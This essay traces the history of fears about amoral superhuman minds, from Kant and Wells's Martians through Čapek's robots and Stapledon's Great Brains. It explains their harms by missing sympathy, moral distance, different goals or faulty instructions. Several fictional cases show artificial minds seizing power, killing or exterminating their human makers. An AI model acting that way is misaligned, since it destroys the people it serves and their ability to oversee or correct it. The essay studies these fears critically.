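# Fears of alien or superhuman minds with no moral constraint, from H.G. Wells's Martians to AI

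## Before Wells: superior minds were usually expected to be better ones

The fear of a mind more capable than a human one and without moral constraint recurs in fiction, philosophy and, more recently, debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known early form is the Martian invasion in H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Twentieth-century writers imagined such minds in artificially bred humans, robots and computers, and since the 1990s philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether an advanced AI system could have one.

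All versions of this fear raise the question of whether greater intelligence brings greater goodness. If it does, people have little to fear from a superior mind, but if a mind can be more intelligent without being better, much depends on what it wants. Before Wells, most writers who took up the question leaned towards yes.

An amoral mind reasons well, but no moral consideration limits what it does. It differs from a wicked mind, which recognises a moral rule and breaks it. An amoral mind gives the rule no weight, and it may behave well for years if doing so happens to suit it.

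There are four common explanations of why a powerful mind might harm people without restraint, and they are easily confused. The first is missing sympathy, where the mind lacks the feelings that make others' suffering matter to it. A man who feels nothing when his victim screams can go on cutting. The second is moral distance, where the mind has a morality but does not extend it to beings it ranks far below itself, as when a kind and law-abiding cook drops a live lobster into boiling water. The third is different goals, where the harm is a side effect of pursuing ends that have nothing to do with the victims, as when engineers dam a valley and drown its ants without any ill will toward them. The fourth is faulty instructions, where the mind causes harm by following its orders. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an enchanted broom fetches water exactly as told and floods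 the house.

The cook and the engineers have consciences, so they aren't strictly amoral, but their concern doesn't extend to lobsters or ants. This distinction makes little difference to the lobster, but it affects what could be done. Someone might persuade the cook to stop boiling lobsters, because the cook already accepts that some suffering matters. It would be much harder to persuade the man who feels nothing, while the broom only needs better orders.

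### The older expectation

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant made the most detailed case for the hopeful answer in *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755). He tried to explain the formation of the solar system by mechanical laws alone, and he added a last part about who lives on the planets. He thought that most of them were already inhabited and that the rest would be in time.

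Kant argued that human beings get their ideas through the senses and need nerves and fluids to store and combine them. He thought this material was coarse and sluggish in humans, so that clear thinking is tiring and the mind keeps returning to whatever the senses and passions urge. He blamed this sluggishness for both error and vice. Newton's calculations suggested that planets farther from the sun consist of lighter material, and Kant reasoned that the faint sunlight there could only animate bodies of a finer, more elastic kind. Such bodies would allow quicker and clearer thought, and he held that a mind that thinks clearly enough finds understanding more attractive than pleasure and so masters its passions. He concluded that intellect and virtue both improve with distance from the sun.

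Kant took the length of Jupiter's day as further evidence that its inhabitants surpass us. Jupiter turns once in about ten hours, which leaves five hours of daylight, and a human being would lose much of that to getting up, dressing and eating. He concluded that whoever lives there must work faster than we do. He placed humanity in the middle of his ranking of the planets' inhabitants. On Mercury and Venus, he thought, even the people he considered dullest would pass for Newtons (his examples are a Greenlander and a "Hottentot", so he was evidently ranking human peoples as well as planets). The inhabitants of the outer planets would see Newton as we see a clever ape.

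Kant treated sin separately, suggesting that only a being somewhere between wisdom and unreason can sin. The inhabitants of the far planets may be too wise to sin, and those nearest the sun may be too bound to matter to be responsible for what they do. That leaves the Earth and perhaps Mars, which Kant included so that humans might have the sad comfort of company. Wells later chose Mars as his invaders' home for quite different reasons. Kant called the link between distance from the sun and intellect almost a demonstrated certainty, but he introduced the passage on sin as a digression into fantasy and left the subject to people more at ease with things nobody can prove.

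Kant's moral psychology is more interesting than his astronomy, which is long obsolete. His argument depends on the premise that people do wrong because their reason is too weak to govern their appetites. If so, stronger reason should mean less wrongdoing. His scheme has no place for a mind that calmly and clearly wants something terrible. The beings he imagines on the outer planets are good because they are free from passion, a trait that later authors would treat as the frightening thing about a superior mind.

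Kant needs none of the four explanations because those beings do no harm. He also never has them meet anybody, so he does not address how they would treat their inferiors. He comes closest in a borrowed joke about lice that live on a beggar's head and think it is the whole world until one of them discovers a nobleman's head. Kant wrote that human beings flatter themselves in the same way, although nature leaves both species to the same general laws. But the indifference he describes is that of natural law, not of anyone on Saturn.

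In *Micromegas*, a comic tale that its editors date to 1752, the French writer Voltaire imagined two giants visiting Earth. Micromegas, from a planet of the star Sirius, is 120,000 feet tall and belongs to a people with almost a thousand senses. His friend from Saturn is about 6,000 feet tall and has 72. They walk round the globe in 36 hours before they find out that anyone lives there. Through a microscope, Micromegas spots a ship carrying philosophers home from the Arctic. He lifts it onto his fingernail, taking care not to crush it, makes an ear trumpet out of nail parings to hear the passengers, and offers them his protection.

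Voltaire's tale comes close to being about moral distance, an idea he ridicules. The Saturnian at first thinks it absurd that humans, who are specks to him, could have souls, but he changes his mind when one of them surveys him and calculates his height. Micromegas needs less persuading, because he had already learned on Saturn that a thinking being is not ridiculous for being only 6,000 feet tall. On Earth he concludes that size is no guide to intelligence. He judges beings by their thought, so the moral distance closes as soon as he hears the humans talk sense.

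Micromegas does come close to exterminating humanity, for a reason that fits none of the four explanations. His moral concern extends to human beings, and their conduct disgusts him. When the philosophers tell him that 100,000 men in hats are fighting 100,000 men in turbans over a patch of mud (the Crimea), he feels like taking three steps and crushing the whole anthill. One of the humans talks him out of it, saying that people are already destroying themselves fast enough and that the guilty ones are the rulers who order massacres from their offices. His anger turns to pity.

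Voltaire was less optimistic than Kant that superior minds would be good ones. In his tale, Sirius has its own ignorant mufti, who gets a book by Micromegas condemned by jurists who have not read it, and the court banishes him for 800 years. The visitors to Earth also eat two mountains for lunch, and one of them thinks the planet is empty. This is the closest the tale comes to harm from different goals, but Voltaire treats it as a joke and doesn't ask who lived on the mountains.

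### Two nineteenth-century departures

The hopeful view always had a rival in the Christian tradition of the fallen angel, a superior intelligence that does harm. John Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667) made Satan eloquent and even sympathetic. But Satan knows what goodness is and rebels against it, so he is wicked rather than amoral. Mary Shelley took Milton as a model for *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, published anonymously in January 1818. In its epigraph, taken from *Paradise Lost*, Adam asks his Maker whether he had requested to be made.

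In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein makes a creature and then abandons him. The creature is taller, stronger and more agile than any man, and he learns fast. Hidden in a hovel beside a cottage, he picks up French by listening to the family teach it to a foreign guest, and he learns it faster than she does. He also has moral feelings before anyone has taught him any. At first he steals the family's food at night. When he sees that this leaves them hungry, he stops, lives on berries and nuts, and begins cutting their firewood in secret. He weeps when he hears what happened to the native peoples of America.

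Shelley then undoes this step by step. The creature introduces himself to the blind old father, who treats him kindly, but the son comes in and beats the creature with a stick. The creature could tear the son limb from limb but holds back. That night he declares war on the whole human species, but by the next day he has calmed down and plans to approach the old man again. The family flees, and he burns the empty cottage. Later he pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and her companion shoots him. He again vows vengeance on all mankind, but he kills nobody until he meets a small boy who screams at the sight of him and turns out to be a member of the Frankenstein family. The boy is his first victim.

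Frankenstein's creature says that he is malicious because he is miserable. The poet Percy Shelley, Mary Shelley's husband, agreed in a review that the *Athenaeum* printed in 1832, ten years after his death. Lit Hub's *Read Percy Shelley's Review of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein* quotes the moral he drew: "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked."

Other characters in the novel dispute this. Victor accuses the creature of unparalleled malignity and warns Walton, the explorer who records the story, about his powers of persuasion. Walton tells the creature to his face that he regrets only that Victor has escaped him by dying. The suspicion is fair, since most of what readers know about the creature's early kindness comes from the creature. But in the last scene he grieves over Victor's body when he has nothing left to gain by pretending, says that remorse poisoned him even while he was killing,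 and leaves to burn himself to death.

If that is right, a lack of sympathy is the wrong explanation for the creature, because he has sympathy but finds nobody to return it. The other three explanations don't account for the murders either, since they are deliberate, personal and not ordered by anyone. Shelley changed the source of goodness. Kant had attributed it to a being's physical constitution, so a being with the right body would reliably stay good. The creature's goodness depends instead on how others treat him, and he can lose it. When he asks for a companion, Victor therefore refuses, fearing that two such beings might lay waste to the world. On his deathbed Victor still thinks he was right, because his duty to the human species involved more happiness and misery than his duty to one creature.

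The other departure from the expectation that superior minds would be better ones came from Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, whose argument did not depend on a maker's guilt. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, following the mineral, the vegetable and the animal. In his account, usefulness to people determines which machines survive and multiply, as natural selection does for animals. His example of descent was the small, refined pocket watch, whose ancestors were the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines ever more power and more capacity to regulate themselves, a capacity that would one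 day be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

The successors Butler describes closely resemble Kant's people of the outer planets. They surpass us in self-control as well as power, and have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice". Butler expects us to become to them what horses and dogs are to us. He thinks we will probably be better off than in our present wild state, because on the whole we treat our animals kindly.

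Butler's second and stronger reason to expect good treatment is that the machines will need us. They cannot eat us as we eat sheep, and they depend on people to feed them, mend them and build new ones. Their kindness would come from self-interest, so it would last only as long as they depended on us. That dependence might end, since the Press letter notes that machines already help to make machines and could in time develop reproductive organs of their own. Butler thinks this is very far off, and he does not say how machines would treat people afterwards.

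Of the four explanations, only moral distance really applies to Butler's machines, and only mildly. They rank people below themselves and look after them as livestock. This is less comforting than Butler makes it sound, since an owner who treats horses well still decides which of them breed and when they die. Missing sympathy is only a possibility. In Butler's telling, a being with no shame or guilty conscience is serene because it has done nothing to feel guilty about. But the same description would fit a being that could do anything and feel nothing.

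Butler has just said that the machines would be kind rulers, but he ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" on every one of them, so his complaint is about who rules. He adds that if people cannot bring themselves to do this, it proves they are already slaves. He later expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people have taken this advice and destroyed their machines.

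It is uncertain how much of this Butler meant. Reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied this, professed the deepest admiration for Darwin, and described the machine argument as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book he declined to name. So he probably did not intend it as a forecast, though the mathematician Alan Turing borrowed it for one about eighty years later.

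## 1893 to 1901: how Wells reasoned his way to the Martians

H. G. Wells, born in 1866, studied on a government scholarship at the Normal School of Science in South Kensington, where he learned biology from the physiologist Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's closest allies. He left in 1887 without a degree, but Huxley's view of evolution stayed with him. It gave no reason to expect, as Kant had, that minds would grow more virtuous as they grew more intelligent. Wells spent much of the 1890s working out what might happen instead.

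### Huxley's garden

In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, Huxley argued that a society makes moral progress by fighting natural selection. Many of his contemporaries thought that the struggle for existence, having improved plants and animals, would improve human society too. Huxley replied that they had confused the fittest with the best. Fitness depends on conditions, and if our hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens. He granted that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist. To Huxley, being good meant holding back and helping the same competitors one would push aside to succeed in the struggle for existence.

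Huxley explained the origin of conscience in a long introduction to the lecture, published in *Evolution and Ethics, and Other Essays* (1894). He started with the affection between parents and children, which the long human infancy strengthens, but he gave more weight to imitation. People catch one another's moods without meaning to, and Huxley thought no other "emotional chameleon" compared with the human being. People come to judge others by their own sympathies and themselves by other people's, until they cannot think of certain acts without disapproval. The result is conscience, which he called "organized and personified sympathy".

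Reasoning plays almost no part in Huxley's account of conscience, so a creature whose ancestors had no families and never caught each other's moods might reason very well and have no conscience. Conscience might also not extend beyond the group, because Huxley thought it had spread by helping groups hold together against their rivals. He asked what would become of a garden if the gardener applied the golden rule to slugs, and he doubted that any state could live by it.

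Huxley's larger example was Tasmania. He wrote that English colonists there behave like gardeners, clearing away the native plants, driving out or killing the animals and bringing in their own. He then imagined an administrator set over the colony, as far above human beings in power and intelligence as they are above their cattle. This ruler would first get rid of the native rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants". Once the settlers had multiplied beyond what the land could feed, he would put away the incurably ill, the old and the surplus babies, as a gardener pulls up spare seedlings. Huxley meant this as a warning to people who wanted to improve society by selective breeding. He thought that some governments were ruthless enough to do this, but that none was intelligent enough.

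### From the big brain to Mars

Other writers gave a more physical reason to distrust intelligence. The literary scholar Anne Stiles describes them in *Literature in Mind*, a study of Wells and the psychology and philosophy journal *Mind*. From the middle of the nineteenth century, doctors had linked genius with insanity. The journalist John Ferguson Nisbet, the eugenicist Francis Galton and the physician Max Nordau argued that the growth of the human brain had weakened muscles, lowered fertility and dulled moral feelings. *Mind* reviewed works by all three. On this view, a genius was already slightly damaged, and a species that kept getting more intelligent would continue to decline physically and morally.

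Stiles thinks that Wells drew on these arguments and used the same over-evolved brain three times, in Dr Moreau, the Martians and the people of the moon. Moreau doesn't quite fit, because he is an ordinary human being. In *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896) he cuts up living animals to turn them into people, ignores their pain, and tells his visitor that the study of nature makes a man as remorseless as nature. He seems to illustrate Huxley's warning against taking natural selection as a guide to conduct more than a theory about brain size.

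Wells first described the big-brained creature as a joke. "The Man of the Year Million" appeared in the *Pall Mall Gazette* on 6 November 1893, a few months after Huxley's lecture, and the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Wells, H G* ranks it as the most ambitious and important of his early articles. It is written as a summary of a book by a fictional Professor Holzkopf (German for "blockhead"), who argues that humans live by their brains as birds live by their wings. Machines already replace muscles, and knives and forks replace teeth, so the unused parts will shrink. Only the hand, which the brain needs, will grow. Chemists will learn to digest food outside the body. The Professor cites a parasitic crustacean whose gut has become a useless solid cord because it absorbs food from the fluid around it, and he sees no reason why people shouldn't change in the same way. Their descendants will hop about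 on enormous hands and eat by bathing in a tub of nutritive fluid. *Punch* mocked them with a poem and a sketch.

Two of the Professor's predictions near the end are less funny. He expects other species to die out once chemists can make food from rock and sunlight, because people will no longer need them and nothing survives for long that can neither resist nor be useful. Butler had relied on mutual need to keep his machines kind, and Wells removes that need. In the version Wells reprinted in 1897, the Professor also expects emotion to "fall within the scheme of reason", and refers readers to the philosopher Herbert Spencer's *The Data of Ethics* (1879) for the reasons. Spencer had argued there that evolution would eventually make people enjoy helping one another. Wells applied this cheerful forecast to a race of "great unemotional intelligences, and little hearts" that tunnels ever deeper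 into a freezing Earth.

Around the same time, Wells argued almost the opposite in *The Extinction of Man*. He pointed out that the fossil record contains no really dominant species that was succeeded by its own descendants. He thought such species fall at the height of their power, usually to some obscure rival, and suggested giant crabs, octopuses that prey on bathers, African army ants or a new disease as possible threats to humanity. If he was right, the man of the year million would never exist. But the two essays fit together if the big-brained creature evolves somewhere else. It can then be both humanity's future and its rival, which is roughly what the Martians are. Wells used the idea of disease as well, since bacteria eventually kill the Martians.

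According to the science site OpenMind, Wells wrote in an 1896 *Saturday Review* article, "Intelligence on Mars", that it was naive to expect Martians to resemble people. He was working on the novel at the time, and an astronomer in it puts the odds against anything manlike on Mars at a million to one. Yet the narrator later finds it quite credible that the Martians descend from beings not unlike ourselves. As a biologist, Wells probably agreed with the astronomer, but he needed the resemblance for the novel because readers could hardly see their own future in creatures that were merely strange.

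### Why the Martians kill

The Martians land in Surrey in metal cylinders. They burn a party of men who approach them with a white flag, march on London in three-legged fighting machines, and feed on human blood. The narrator writes about philosophy. While the first cylinder is on its way, he is writing a series of papers on how moral ideas will develop as civilisation progresses. After the war he finds the manuscript on his desk, where he had stopped in the middle of a prediction.

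The narrator of *The War of the Worlds* accounts for the Martians' conduct in at least three ways. He begins with their planet, which is older than the Earth and has cooled much further. Its oceans have shrunk to cover only a third of its surface, and the midday temperature at its equator barely reaches that of an English winter. The Martians must leave or die, and the narrator thinks that this necessity has "brightened their intellects, enlarged their powers, and hardened their hearts".

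Much later, trapped in a ruined house, the narrator watches the Martians through a slit in the wall. They are round heads about four feet across, with sixteen tentacles and little inside except brain, lungs and heart. They have no gut, and they inject the blood of living animals (mostly people) straight into their veins. They don't sleep, they have no sexes, and their young bud off from the parent as lily bulbs do. The narrator reasons that digestion and glands affect human moods, so that people are happy or miserable depending on the state of their livers, and that the Martians have risen above such moods. He recalls an article of 1893 by "a certain speculative writer of quasi-scientific repute", which is Wells's joke about himself. He concludes that without the body, the brain would become "a mere selfish intelligence, without any of the emotional substratum of the human being".

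This is a lack of sympathy, and it reverses Kant's argument. Wells agreed with Kant that the passions come from the body, but he noticed that sympathy is one of them. His reasoning has a gap, because a mood caused by indigestion is very different from caring about someone else's pain. Huxley's account of conscience fills part of that gap. He traced sympathy to the relationship between parents and children and to the copying of other people's feelings, and creatures that reproduce by budding may never have had much family life from which sympathy could develop.

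The third explanation is moral distance, which Wells introduces on the first page. "Intellects vast and cool and unsympathetic" study human beings as a man with a microscope studies the creatures in a drop of water. To the Martians we are at least as lowly as monkeys and lemurs are to us. When the narrator describes how they feed, he says an intelligent rabbit would find our own eating habits just as repulsive. He also says that before we judge the Martians too harshly, we should remember what our species did to the bison, the dodo and the Tasmanians, who "in spite of their human likeness, were entirely swept out of existence" by European immigrants within fifty years. He asks whether we are "such apostles of mercy" that we can complain.

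The narrator of this passage shares the attitude he condemns, since he counts the Tasmanians among the "inferior races". The passage is also factually wrong, because although killing, disease and exile destroyed most of the Aboriginal population within a few decades, some survived, and their descendants live in Tasmania today. Wells recalled in 1920 that the idea for the book came from a remark his brother Frank made on a walk in Surrey, and that they had perhaps been talking about Tasmania. He may also have remembered Huxley's colonists. Some later critics read alien invasions as expressions of colonial guilt, and a few have applied that reading to fears of AI.

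The three explanations are compatible, since a Martian could be desperate, cold and contemptuous at once, but the second fits the rest of the book badly. The Martians prepare their invasion with "well-nigh perfect unanimity", and the narrator becomes convinced that they share thoughts directly, without sound or gesture. When a shell kills one of them at Shepperton, the others carry away the wreckage of their comrade. The last one left in London wails until it dies. This doesn't prove that they are fond of each other, but "selfish" seems the wrong word for them. In Huxley's account, self-restraint within a society makes it more formidable to those outside. The Martians look like a species that fully developed its morality among its own members and never thought of extending it to anyone else.

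The Tasmanian comparison further weakens the second explanation. The settlers had stomachs and livers, as well as families and churches. If people with the full range of human emotions could do that to the Tasmanians, the Martians could have invaded without losing any of their emotions.

The plot needs the dying planet, because otherwise the Martians have no reason to come. That alone doesn't explain why they attack, since a desperate people could ask for room or trade for it. A lack of sympathy would explain the attack, but a selfish intelligence would still look for its own advantage and might pretend to negotiate until it was sure of winning. The Martians never even pretend to negotiate, and they burn the men with the white flag much as a householder destroys a wasps' nest, without wondering what the men want. An artilleryman whom the narrator meets late in the book says it was no more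 a war than there is war between men and ants. The narrator thinks the invasion ought at least to have taught people pity for the animals they rule. That lesson only makes sense if the Martians' fault is moral distance, because readers share that fault.

I suspect Wells kept the bodiless brain for a different reason, which is that it removes hope.

If the Martians were only morally distant from humans, somebody might still get through to them, as the humans in Voltaire's tale got through to the Saturnian, but nobody could if the Martians had no feelings to appeal to.

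Braham (2016), in *Wells's Martians as Godwin's Future Humans*, gives more weight to the struggle for survival. Some socialists of the 1890s hoped that human nature would evolve to be less competitive. They drew on the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that creatures pass on to their young the changes they acquire in life. Braham argues that Wells invented the Martians to answer these socialists. Wells sided with the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought that population always presses on the food supply, against William Godwin, who thought that people could perfect themselves. The Martians no longer need to eat, sleep or have sex, but they still have to fight for somewhere to live. Braham's reading explains why Wells gave them these particular improvements. Moral distance could still be part of the explanation, since scarcity can explain why the Martians fight but not why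 they never talk to humans.

### What the first readers expected

Readers in 1897 were used to the idea of superior Martians. The Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli had mapped lines on the planet in 1877 and called them *canali*, or channels. The American astronomer Percival Lowell argued in *Mars* (1895) that they were irrigation works, and The Spectator's *Current Literature* column repeated the suggestion that their builders were beings of "fifty-man power". Wells mentions Schiaparelli in the novel but not Lowell, and his Mars is freezing rather than drying out. According to OpenMind, it is unsettled whether he had read Lowell.

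Nineteenth-century writers had already imagined Martians more advanced than humans, although Wells's narrator complains that none had done so before the invasion. Literary Hub's *A Brief History of Sci-Fi's Love Affair With the Red Planet* describes technologically advanced Martians as the general view, and in Camille Flammarion's *Uranie* (1889) two of them lecture a visiting astronomer on how warlike the Earth is. Wells's Martians were new because they saw no point in lecturing humans.

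Readers were also used to invasion stories. In George Chesney's "The Battle of Dorking" (1871), a German-speaking army advances through Surrey and conquers England, and dozens of imitations followed. Their usual lesson was that Britain should spend more on its defences. Wells sent his Martians through the same countryside, but more defence spending would not have stopped them. The familiar setting made the story easy to set elsewhere, and the 1938 American radio version put the landing in New Jersey.

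The Spectator's *An Invasion from Mars* responded to the novel on 25 September 1897, while *Pearson's Magazine* was still serialising it, and asked whether such a conquest would last. It argued that human conquests soften with time because conquerors and conquered share their humanity. A captive woman may become the king's favourite wife and change his policy, and servants gradually influence the households they work in. No such ties could form with Martians, it argued, because they would look on us as bees, or perhaps as very intelligent beavers. They would pay no more attention to a committee of our religious leaders than we would to a committee of sheep, and might never discover that we had a language.

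The *Spectator* writer then dropped the assumption that the invaders must be worse than we are. Martians of excellent character might find us so foolish and wicked that they thought it their duty to take charge, and might hold the globe "as we hold India". The writer thought their rule would be harder to escape than that of stronger but morally inferior conquerors. People under inferior conquerors can take some comfort from history, because the better people often wins in the end, but the Martians would already be the better people. The writer seems to have intended no criticism of British rule in India.

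### Lasswitz's better Martians

Kurd Lasswitz, a schoolteacher in Gotha who also wrote about Kant, told almost exactly this story in a German novel of the same year, *Auf zwei Planeten* ("On Two Planets"). Three explorers in a balloon reach the North Pole and find a station built by Martians. The Martians look much like people. They have abolished hunger and war at home, and they believe, as Kant did, that every rational being is free and must never serve merely as a tool for others. They want solar energy and air from the Earth, and at first they hope to get them by agreement.

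A clash with a British warship leads to a war, which the Martians win easily. They place much of Europe under a protectorate, disarm its armies and send its people back to school. They mean well, but governing people who cannot resist them makes their officials arrogant and short-tempered, a condition Lasswitz calls *Erdkoller*, or "Earth-frenzy". On Mars, meanwhile, a party that denies human beings the rights of rational persons and wants to exploit the planet gains support.

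Unlike Wells's invaders, Lasswitz's Martians have sympathy and admirable principles. But those principles protect rational beings, and it becomes convenient to doubt whether humans qualify. These Martians can also feel shame, which Wells's cannot. Humans appeal to the Martians' own ideals, many Martians agree with them, and the two planets make peace as equals. The peace doesn't come from argument alone, because humans first secretly build their own airships and seize the Martian stations at the poles.

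### The moon

Wells returned to the subject in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901). Cavor, an unworldly scientist, invents a material that blocks gravity and travels to the moon with Bedford, a bankrupt businessman. Under the surface they find the Selenites, an insect-like people. Wraith, in *Organism and Superorganism*, calls the book Wells's most explicit engagement with the study of insects. The Selenites fit each individual to a single task from birth. Cavor comes across young ones packed into jars with only their forelimbs sticking out, so that they will grow up to tend one kind of machine. The sight upsets him, but he thinks it may be kinder than our practice on Earth of letting children grow into human beings and then making machines of them. The Selenites drug those without work and leave them asleep until they are needed.

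Huxley had described a society like this in the same introduction that contains his Tasmanian colonists. Among bees, he wrote, "each bee has its duty and none has any rights". He thought humans could never live that way, because nobody is born fit for only one job and everybody wants more than a fair share. The Selenites have solved both problems by altering their young. They also have the ruler Huxley could not find among humans, the Grand Lunar, whose brain is many yards across and whose body has almost disappeared. Wraith argues that Selenite society is not quite a superorganism, a colony that thinks as a single animal, because of how knowledge is distributed among its members.

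Stiles groups the Selenites, the moon's inhabitants, with the Martians as amoral, top-heavy creatures. The description fits their anatomy better than their conduct. They show little sympathy for one another as individuals, and readers may well find their nurseries more disturbing than the Martians' heat-ray. But they do not try to conquer anyone, and Bedford does most of the killing in the book, breaking their fragile bodies with his fists and a gold crowbar. The Grand Lunar receives Cavor politely and questions him at length about the Earth.

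Bedford gets home, while Cavor stays behind and sends reports by wireless. In one he describes telling the Grand Lunar about war. Like Voltaire's Micromegas, the Grand Lunar can hardly believe that people kill each other in such numbers, and asks for details, which Cavor supplies with some enthusiasm. Cavor also lets slip that nobody else on Earth knows how to make the material that brought him. Soon afterwards his messages break off mid-sentence, and Bedford concludes that the Selenites have silenced him to keep the rest of humanity away.

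## 1911 to 1937: superhuman minds that people breed or build

Over the few decades after Wells's large-brained Martians, writers imagined superior minds that were born to human parents or made in factories. People therefore had some say in what these minds were like and some responsibility for what they did, whereas nobody on Earth was to blame for the Martians.

J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) is a convenient starting point for the superhuman child in fiction, although superhuman adults appeared earlier. BingeBooks mentions the emotionally chilly superior people of *The Inheritors* (1901), by Joseph Conrad and Ford Madox Ford. Beresford's hero, Victor Stott, is the son of a professional cricketer. He has an enormous head and a stare that adults cannot bear, and as a small child he reads through a rich neighbour's library. He is as cold as Wells's Martians but does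 little harm to anyone. He eventually dies, and Beresford leaves it unclear whether his death is an accident or something more sinister.

### Čapek's robots

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. The factory makes its robots from artificial living matter rather than metal, mixing it in troughs, a thousand robots to a batch, and spinning their nerves and veins in a mill. Old Rossum, who discovered the substance, wanted to make a real human being to prove that God was unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted cheap workers. He reasoned that feeling happy, playing the piano and going for walks don't help a man to weave or count, and he left out everything that made a worker expensive. In the English stage version of 1923, a robot costs $150, including clothes, and three-quarters of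 a cent an hour to run.

Čapek's robots lack sympathy, but that alone does not make them dangerous. In the first act the factory's manager, Domin, asks a robot called Marius whether he would take Sulla, a robot typist, to the dissecting room. Marius says he would, and he cannot tell whether he would be sorry for her. Sulla is just as willing to go. Wells had supposed that a brain without emotions would be selfish, but Čapek noticed that selfishness needs a motive too. The engineers in his play removed that motive along with the emotions, so the robots have no reason of their own to hurt anybody.

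The robots do kill people before they revolt, because people tell them to. By the second act, set ten years later, American workers have smashed the robots that were replacing them, other people have armed the robots against the workers, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Of the four explanations, this is faulty instructions, though the commander wanted a massacre and the robots carried out his order as he intended.

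The revolt instead begins with Helena, who came to the island to liberate the robots and stayed to marry Domin. She persuades the physiologist Dr Gall to make some of the robots more human, hoping that they will understand people better and be unable to hate them. Gall alters a few hundred, chiefly by making them more irritable. One of them, Radius, smashes the statues in the house and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people. When Gall threatens him with the mill that grinds up defective robots, his heart flutters and he sweats with fear. Helena later explains her hope to Domin, who answers, "Nobody can hate man more than man." Radius leads the attack on the factory, and the robots kill every human being but one.

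This reverses the usual assumption, but Čapek's characters don't all accept it. Busman, who keeps the accounts, points out that there is only one of Gall's robots for every million of the old kind. He blames the number of robots the factory sold, and says that demand decided that number. Alquist, the builder, blames greed. Even long before Gall changed anything, a robot would occasionally throw down whatever it was holding and gnash its teeth. The engineers treated this as a mechanical fault, while Helena took it as a sign of a soul. Gall could still be responsible, because a few robots who want something could be enough to lead millions who do as they are told.

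In their manifesto, the rebels call human beings parasites and order robots to kill them all, spare the factories and then go back to work. They let Alquist live because he works with his hands, as they do. So they have a crude morality, in which standing comes from work and people who have stopped working have none. This is moral distance, and the robots might have learned it from their makers, who valued them only for their work. When Alquist asks a year later why they destroyed mankind, Radius tells him to "read history" and says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human.

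In Čapek's epilogue, Alquist meets two humanised robots, Primus and a second Helena, who laugh and are shy with each other. When he tests them by proposing to dissect Helena, Primus threatens to kill him if he tries. In these robots, as in people, the capacity for love comes with a capacity for violence, but Čapek doesn't conclude that robots should have stayed unable to feel.

*R.U.R.* is openly about industrial labour, and Čapek was not the first to give a machine a worker's grievances. *RADIUM AGE AI* (Joshua Glenn, 2022) describes an 1894 story by Adeline Knapp in which a shoemaker's stamping machine demands wages and loses the argument. It also describes two works that connect thinking machines with the First World War or its weapons. In Frigyes Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), peaceful, musical machine-people regard organic life as a disease of matter and are pleased that the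 war looks likely to wipe out humanity. In Guy Dent's *Emperor of the If* (1926), people shelter from poison gas inside machines, and the machines begin to revolt a war later.

### The Great Brains

Olaf Stapledon was a British philosopher who, according to the bookseller Blackwell's, turned to fiction to reach a wider public. His *Last and First Men* (1930) is a history of roughly the next two billion years, narrated from Neptune by one of the last humans. We are the First Men in this history, and the Third Men are a six-fingered species with a great feeling for animals. The Third Men fight religious wars over whether to make a super-brain, and those in favour eventually get their own region to work in.

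Stapledon lists their four methods as selective breeding and changes to the germ cells, the fertilised egg and the growing body. Their first promising product, a brain twelve feet across, goes mad and dies after four years. Centuries later they grow another brain through the pigeonholes of a concrete turret forty feet wide. It has an electric pump for a heart and a chemical factory for a gut, and takes nearly fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent. Ten years later it has learned everything its makers can teach and has decided that much of their teaching is nonsense.

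Stapledon's Great Brain resembles Wells's bodiless brain, and Stapledon explains its coldness in the same way. Its makers stunted its body and lower brain, which removed nearly all its instincts except curiosity and the urge to construct things. It is "without the bowels of mercy" both figuratively and literally.

Stapledon's superhuman becomes an autocrat without having to seize power, because he solves his people's social problems as a pastime and they ask for more and more advice. He has worked out an accurate psychology of emotions he does not share, and he uses their religion, which he despises, for his own ends. His breeders produce him deliberately and adore him, although Huxley had invented his own superhuman administrator as a warning to would-be breeders of men.

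After three thousand years the first Brain makes some ten thousand others like himself to help with his research. Stapledon has them rule for another three thousand years before the research stalls. The Brains then decide to multiply a thousandfold and devote the whole planet to research. They order the slaughter of all useless animals, which take too many resources to keep. The Third Men rebel, which requires only cutting a few power cables or withholding food, and some of the Brains starve. The surviving Brains breed an army of slaves whose wills they control by telepathy. The army exterminates the rest of the Third Men, except for a few specimens kept in cages.

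Two of the four explanations apply here. One is that the Brains have different goals. They want to continue their research, but people and animals use up what it needs, and the people then threaten to stop it altogether. The other is that the Brains lack sympathy, so nothing holds them back. But Stapledon complicates this, much as Čapek did, by showing that a little feeling makes the Brains worse. While the research goes well, they are dispassionate and rule with some justice. When it fails, they become jealous of their servants' friendships and love affairs, without admitting it to themselves, and rule more harshly.

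The next part of the story has no parallel in Wells. The Brains spend thousands of years torturing the caged specimens to find a better design for a brain. They find none, but they slowly notice that the captives value one another, and art, with the same clear conviction the Brains have about knowledge. They had always put this down to stupidity, but now they conclude that their own worst defect is "the limitation of their insight into values", caused by having too little body and lower brain. They cannot repair themselves, but they still want complete knowledge and reason that only a more balanced kind of mind could attain it, so they start making their own replacements.

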